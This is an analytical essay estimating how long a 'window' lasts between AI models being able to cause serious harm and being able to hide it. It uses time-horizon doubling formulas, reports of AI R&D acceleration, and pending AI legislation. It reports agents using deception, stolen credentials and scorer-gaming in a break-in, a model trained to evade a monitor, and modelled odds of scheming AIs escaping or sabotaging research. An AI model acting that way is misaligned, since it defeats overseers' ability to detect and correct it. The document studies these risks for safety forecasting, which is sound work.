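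One of several competing bills, a reworked FRONTIER Act, would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). House Democrats have already asked five companies to report misalignment incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them (National Law Review, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, 2026). That would shorten the long delays between discovery and disclosure seen this year. But because the deadline starts at detection, it gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, so auditors also need to check the companies' monitoring.

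Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under it, the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than a billion dollars in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. No incident disclosed so far has done that much harm. Officials could argue that a smaller incident foreshadowed a larger one, but they would have to win that argument in court while the model was in use.

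State laws are further ahead. Tam's *United States* lists California's, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027. Both states settled on their laws before the July break-in, so neither law was a response to it.

### Kokotajlo and Shah, tested

Kokotajlo expected weak warning shots to increase caution only moderately, and thought a large increase would require a failed takeover. Shah expected even weak ones to bring a major increase, unless people were already being very careful.

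So far 2026 looks more like Kokotajlo's prediction. Rai reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called the incidents early warning shots. Companies paused for weeks, then resumed with better monitoring. The federal government declined to impose binding rules. If a major increase in caution means a long slowdown by developers, or someone having the power to compel one, it hasn't happened.

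Shah has some good replies. Neither of them defined "major", and a company that stops its most advanced training twice in two months is doing more than "moderate" might suggest. His main examples were also AIs that deceive people for gain, while most of the July agents were trying to fool a scoring program. A sceptic could dismiss those agents as over-eager test-takers, but not an AI that had embezzled a company's money. Governments are also slow, and the new Congress, which doesn't sit until January, may yet pass something.

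The prospects for legislation are mixed. A National Law Review article, in which lawyers advise companies on what to prepare for, cites an October survey where 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. But most bills would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has opposed binding rules. The article says comprehensive legislation may stay out of reach "absent a major AI incident", which is almost exactly Kokotajlo's view.

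## How long the window might last

Short pauses and slow laws do little harm if the window stays open for a decade, but a great deal if it closes within a year. Nobody can measure in advance how long it will stay open, but a simple formula shows what its length depends on.

### The gap and the speed

The window's length is the gap in capability between its two edges divided by the speed at which models improve. Putting numbers on this requires a scale for capability, and the usual choice is the time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so each doubling takes about as long as the last. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the horizons at the lower and upper edges and $d$ is the doubling time, the length is

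$$L = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{h_2}{h_1}\right)$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model can do serious harm once its time horizon reaches 4 hours and can reliably hide it at 160 hours. The window would then span a 40-fold increase in time horizon, or about 5.3 doublings, and how long it lasts would depend on the doubling time. METR (2026) estimated three doubling times from different stretches of its data, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a fourth.

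| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Length of the example window |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | About 16 months |
| 4 months | Newsroom America, on METR's plot | About 21 months |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | About 23 months |
| 196 days | METR, all models since 2019 | About 34 months |

The window's length depends more on the speed of progress than on the exact position of either edge. Misplacing an edge by a factor of two changes the length by one doubling time, which is a few months, but the same error in the speed halves or doubles the whole length.

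### Why the figure is fragile

The upper edge in the example is far beyond what anyone can measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, so even after testing, the model's place on the trend is uncertain by nearly 11 months, at 89 days per doubling.

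The estimated length of the window also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged and revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That change alone shortens the example window from 19 months to 16.

Some other errors affect the estimate less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out of $h_2/h_1$ and leaves the window's length unchanged. A 2.3-fold error at only one edge would change the length by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a four-month doubling time.

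Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour, so models crossed this easier range during the years that produced METR's fastest doubling times. Progress beyond that range could be slower, which would make the window longer.

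Hiding harm also takes more reliability than doing it. A group of agents can do harm by getting into one server in twenty attempts, but an agent that fails to hide even one act in twenty gives itself away. Unreliable systems should therefore be able to do serious harm well before they can hide it, which is a good reason to expect a fairly long window. But this assumes that failures are spread evenly across tasks, and they may not be. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If hiding works like that, a model could conceal some kinds of act every time while failing to conceal others, and people would get warnings only about the kinds it failed to conceal.

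Skill at hiding also need not grow with task length. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the model succeeded. But fooling an attentive overseer depends on judging what she will notice. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported on tests that included tasks requiring judgement. In one of them, according to Newsroom America, models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. If models lag on judgement in general, their skill at hiding should lag behind their skill at hacking.

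But training can reward a model for hiding and check whether it succeeded. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI made a monitor's verdict part of the reward. The model could earn points by not setting off the monitor, and it learned to do so. A developer who does this, even by accident, gives the model the same kind of practice at hiding that made it good at coding.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, so claims about how big an improvement was have no firm meaning. The window's length still has meaning, because models gain the ability to do serious harm, and the ability to hide it, on particular dates whatever scale anyone uses. But his argument means that a steady trend in task length is weak evidence about when models will learn to hide harm.

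### When the upper edge moves

The formula treats the upper edge as fixed, but it rises when overseers get better. Suppose better monitoring doubles the horizon a model needs for reliable concealment every $m$ months. Models then gain on the upper edge only by the difference between the two rates, and the length becomes

$$L = \frac{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}{1/d - 1/m}$$

With $d$ at four months and $m$ at twelve, the example window lasts about 32 months instead of 21. If monitoring improved as fast as the models did, the window would never close. If monitoring got worse, for instance because models stopped writing down their reasoning, $m$ would be negative and the window would close sooner.

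Nobody has a good estimate of $m$. METR said in its *Progress Report* (2025) that it aimed to establish scaling laws for automated monitors, meaning rules for how their effectiveness changes with capability. Until those laws are known, anyone forecasting the window's upper edge has to guess how much monitors will improve.

### The part people can use

A warning near the end of the window may come too late for anyone to act on it. The usable part of the window is its full length minus the time it takes to detect misbehaviour and respond to it.

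If detection takes three months, as it did for outsiders with the German wiki, a company that then needs two months to fix its safeguards would have 11 months left in a 16-month window. A legislature that needs a year after detection to pass a law would have one month left. In the 34-month window, the company would have 29 months left and the legislature 19.

Models also improve before the public learns what earlier ones did. The public learned of the wiki activity 103 days after it began. If the length of the longest task that the best models could manage doubled every 89 days, it would have more than doubled in that time, so the public would have been discussing agents that were already out of date.

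Responding faster can add as much usable time as better monitoring. At a four-month doubling time, responding six months sooner adds as much as making the upper edge of the window 2.8 times higher. This is the main appeal of the warning levels that Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in February. They want companies and officials to agree on responses before anyone crosses a threshold, so that when an incident occurs they can follow a plan instead of debating what to do.

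### AI that speeds up AI research

The formula also assumes that the doubling time is constant. If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more, each doubling could take less time than the one before. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI designs its own successors without human help.

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the example window shrinks from 21 months to about 14. With this kind of loop, the window would last less than 20 months even if concealment were very hard, because the doubling times can't add up to more than that.

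The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic improves its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it used to, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

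If that speed-up applied to the whole industry and to time horizons, the 21-month window would shrink to about 11 months, or to between 7 and 16 months using METR's wider range. This probably overstates the effect, because a four-month doubling time drawn from recent models already includes some of the speed-up.

Outsiders can't check METR's conclusions well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He may be right, but readers still have to trust METR on a question where its own staff disagreed.

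Anthropic's employees estimated a much larger effect. In informal polls, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

### Is the loop self-sustaining?

A loop sustains itself only if each speed-up produces a larger one. A single doubling of speed could be the start of such a loop or a one-off gain from giving every researcher a good assistant.

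Published estimates of Anthropic's speed-up rose during the autumn. In September the company's report on Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more, its report on Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's October figure was 1.9. But METR's figure is higher partly because it included unreleased models, so the three estimates don't show that the speed-up itself grew. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, although it had changed its mind about this several times during the study. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

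OpenAI has published more data than Anthropic. In September it released its first figures on how often its agents completed real research tasks of different lengths, and it updated them in November. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update, agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents now do better on the longer tasks than they did on the shorter ones in March, so if the mix of tasks stayed the same, the length they can handle at a given success rate more than doubled in well under a year. That is compatible with every doubling time in the table above. OpenAI warns that the mix may have changed, because staff may give better models different work.

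There is also good evidence against a self-sustaining loop. OpenAI's researchers said that people still came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI calculates that its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the index, estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, far from double. METR says that causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it.

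The loop may also help developers with some tasks more than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. Designing good tests is a large part of oversight, and their quality is hard to check automatically. If AI speeds up capabilities research more than oversight research, $d$ falls but $m$ doesn't, and the window shrinks faster than either figure suggests.

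### Fast and slow forecasts

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that a simple extrapolation from METR's report suggests full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he allows that bottlenecks might appear or the labs might stop. If he is right, the exact position of the window's upper edge makes very little difference to how many months are left, and a law that takes a year to pass will come too late unless legislators have already started on it.

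An essay called *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that growth would slow that year or the next. It argued that the fast doubling since 2024 came from a surge in reinforcement learning, which developers could expand very quickly while it used a small part of their computing budget, but not once it used a large part. If growth returned to its long-run rate, the example window would last nearly three years.

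In a more basic objection, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses data from inside the companies to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Naam got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolating from benchmarks gives figures 41 and 33 times higher. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Epoch's own test, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), gave a similar result. It gave six models tasks from the institute's daily work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

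Naam's evidence is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will soon do a year's work unaided. It is much weaker evidence about when the window opened. The July agents did serious damage to Hugging Face even though models of their kind could reliably finish only short pieces of real work. They managed it because there were hundreds of them and one working credential was enough. If Naam is right, his evidence mainly suggests that the window will close later, because models do badly at messy work such as keeping up a deception among real colleagues.

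EleutherAI, a research group, has modelled the race between misbehaving AI and its overseers without using time horizons. In its model, cooperative AI work helps build successors that can be overseen, uncooperative work helps build successors that are harder to oversee, and some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems. In its central estimate, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of all AI labour, well above the 10% that the group treats as high risk. The group measures time from "parity", the point at which AI labour doubles the speed of progress. In the runs that go badly, the uncooperative share typically passes 20% about 1.4 years after parity, and in the fastest runs about five months after.

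METR's figures put Anthropic close to parity in October 2026, since four fifths of a doubling is an 80% gain. If so, the fastest failures would reach 20% around March 2027 and the typical ones around March 2028. EleutherAI says no single path in its model is likely, and one company's speed on checkable tasks is a rough stand-in for parity. The dates therefore show only that a separate method also gives a window of months to a couple of years.

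In the model, observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, because uncooperative systems weaken the signal without removing it, so there is some hope of a warning. But every path in the model that ends well has a similar-looking path that ends badly, so people watching the signal would often have to act before they knew which one they were on.

### Counting chances as well as months

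A long window helps little if a schemer needs only one successful attempt. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, has said that he wouldn't be shocked if an early schemer had only about a 1% chance of escaping even a fairly irresponsible company each time it tried. If that loose guess is right and attempts are independent, the total chance of escape is about 10% after ten attempts, 39% after fifty and 50% after 69.

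The length of the window therefore matters partly because a longer window allows more attempts. An agent that tried once a month would make 21 attempts in a 21-month window, for a total escape risk of 19%. If a thousand copies each tried once on the same day, at least one would almost certainly escape, unless people stopped them after the first few attempts.

The risk that a system escapes depends heavily on how many failed attempts people notice before they stop it. Suppose people notice 90% of failed attempts. If they stop the system for good the first time they notice one, the chance that it escapes before then is about 1.1%. If they wait for the third, the chance is about 3.3%, and if they wait for the tenth, it is nearly 11%. If they notice only 10% of failed attempts but still stop the system the first time they notice one, the chance is about 9%, almost as high as when they notice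 90% and wait for the tenth.

Shlegeris worries about this delay. He thinks it is quite plausible that people inside a company will believe a model is scheming, fail to train the behaviour out of it, and deploy it anyway, through recklessness or because of competition.

The 1% chance of escape per attempt is also unlikely to stay fixed. Suppose it doubles after every ten attempts because the models are improving. The chance of at least one escape in thirty attempts is then 51%, compared with 26% at a constant 1%. The early attempts are the safest to learn from, and if people don't learn from one, they will face a stronger system the next time.

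A scheming AI that stayed inside its company and quietly sabotaged research, like CoCo-Q in Redwood's vignette, could do more harm than one that escaped. An escaped copy would still need computing power to run on, and at this level of ability it might struggle to get much. A count of escape attempts would not include the sabotage.

### Dating the edges

If serious harm means breaking into real companies, the window had opened by April 2026, when the earliest of the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July took place. AISI's tests fit this date, since Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the simulated network attack and Mythos Preview finished it that same month. The date is uncertain by at least several months, because an older model with the right access and a reason to attack might have managed something similar. If serious harm means billions of dollars in damage, no disclosed incident shows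 that the window has opened, though ordinary software with enough access has caused losses that large.

The warning levels of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give another way to date the window. Level 4 on their scale of 0 to 5 lists widespread incidents in real use, three or more danger signs in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. The July break-in clearly caused measurable harm, and it involved deception, stolen credentials and attempts to fool a scorer. But it was one incident that started in a test, so whether it reached level 4 depends on whether a case must meet every condition.

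The date of the upper edge depends on what overseers can see. Astra may have reached it by September 2026, five months after the April intrusions, for overseers who see only a model's reasoning, but it comes later for those who also see the model's actions. Assuming a lower edge of 16 hours in April 2026 and the invented upper edge of 160 hours, the window would close in early 2027 if the doubling time is 89 days, around May 2027 if it is four months, and in early 2028 if it is 196 days. This one-year range comes only from differences in doubling time, and varying the upper edge as well would widen it.

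Public records also lag behind what companies run internally. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and outsiders have seen no tests of how well those models can hide harmful behavior. If one of them could already hide serious harm, the public record would not show it.

Nobody knows whether models can already hide subtle sabotage, and we may find out only in hindsight. EleutherAI recommends preserving old models and the settings in which they worked, so that people can examine them later with better tools. It found signs in Anthropic's published reports that newer audits uncover more misbehaviour in the same model than older ones did. If audits in 2027 or 2028 found a lot of hidden sabotage by 2026 models, the window for that kind of harm would turn out to have closed by 2026.
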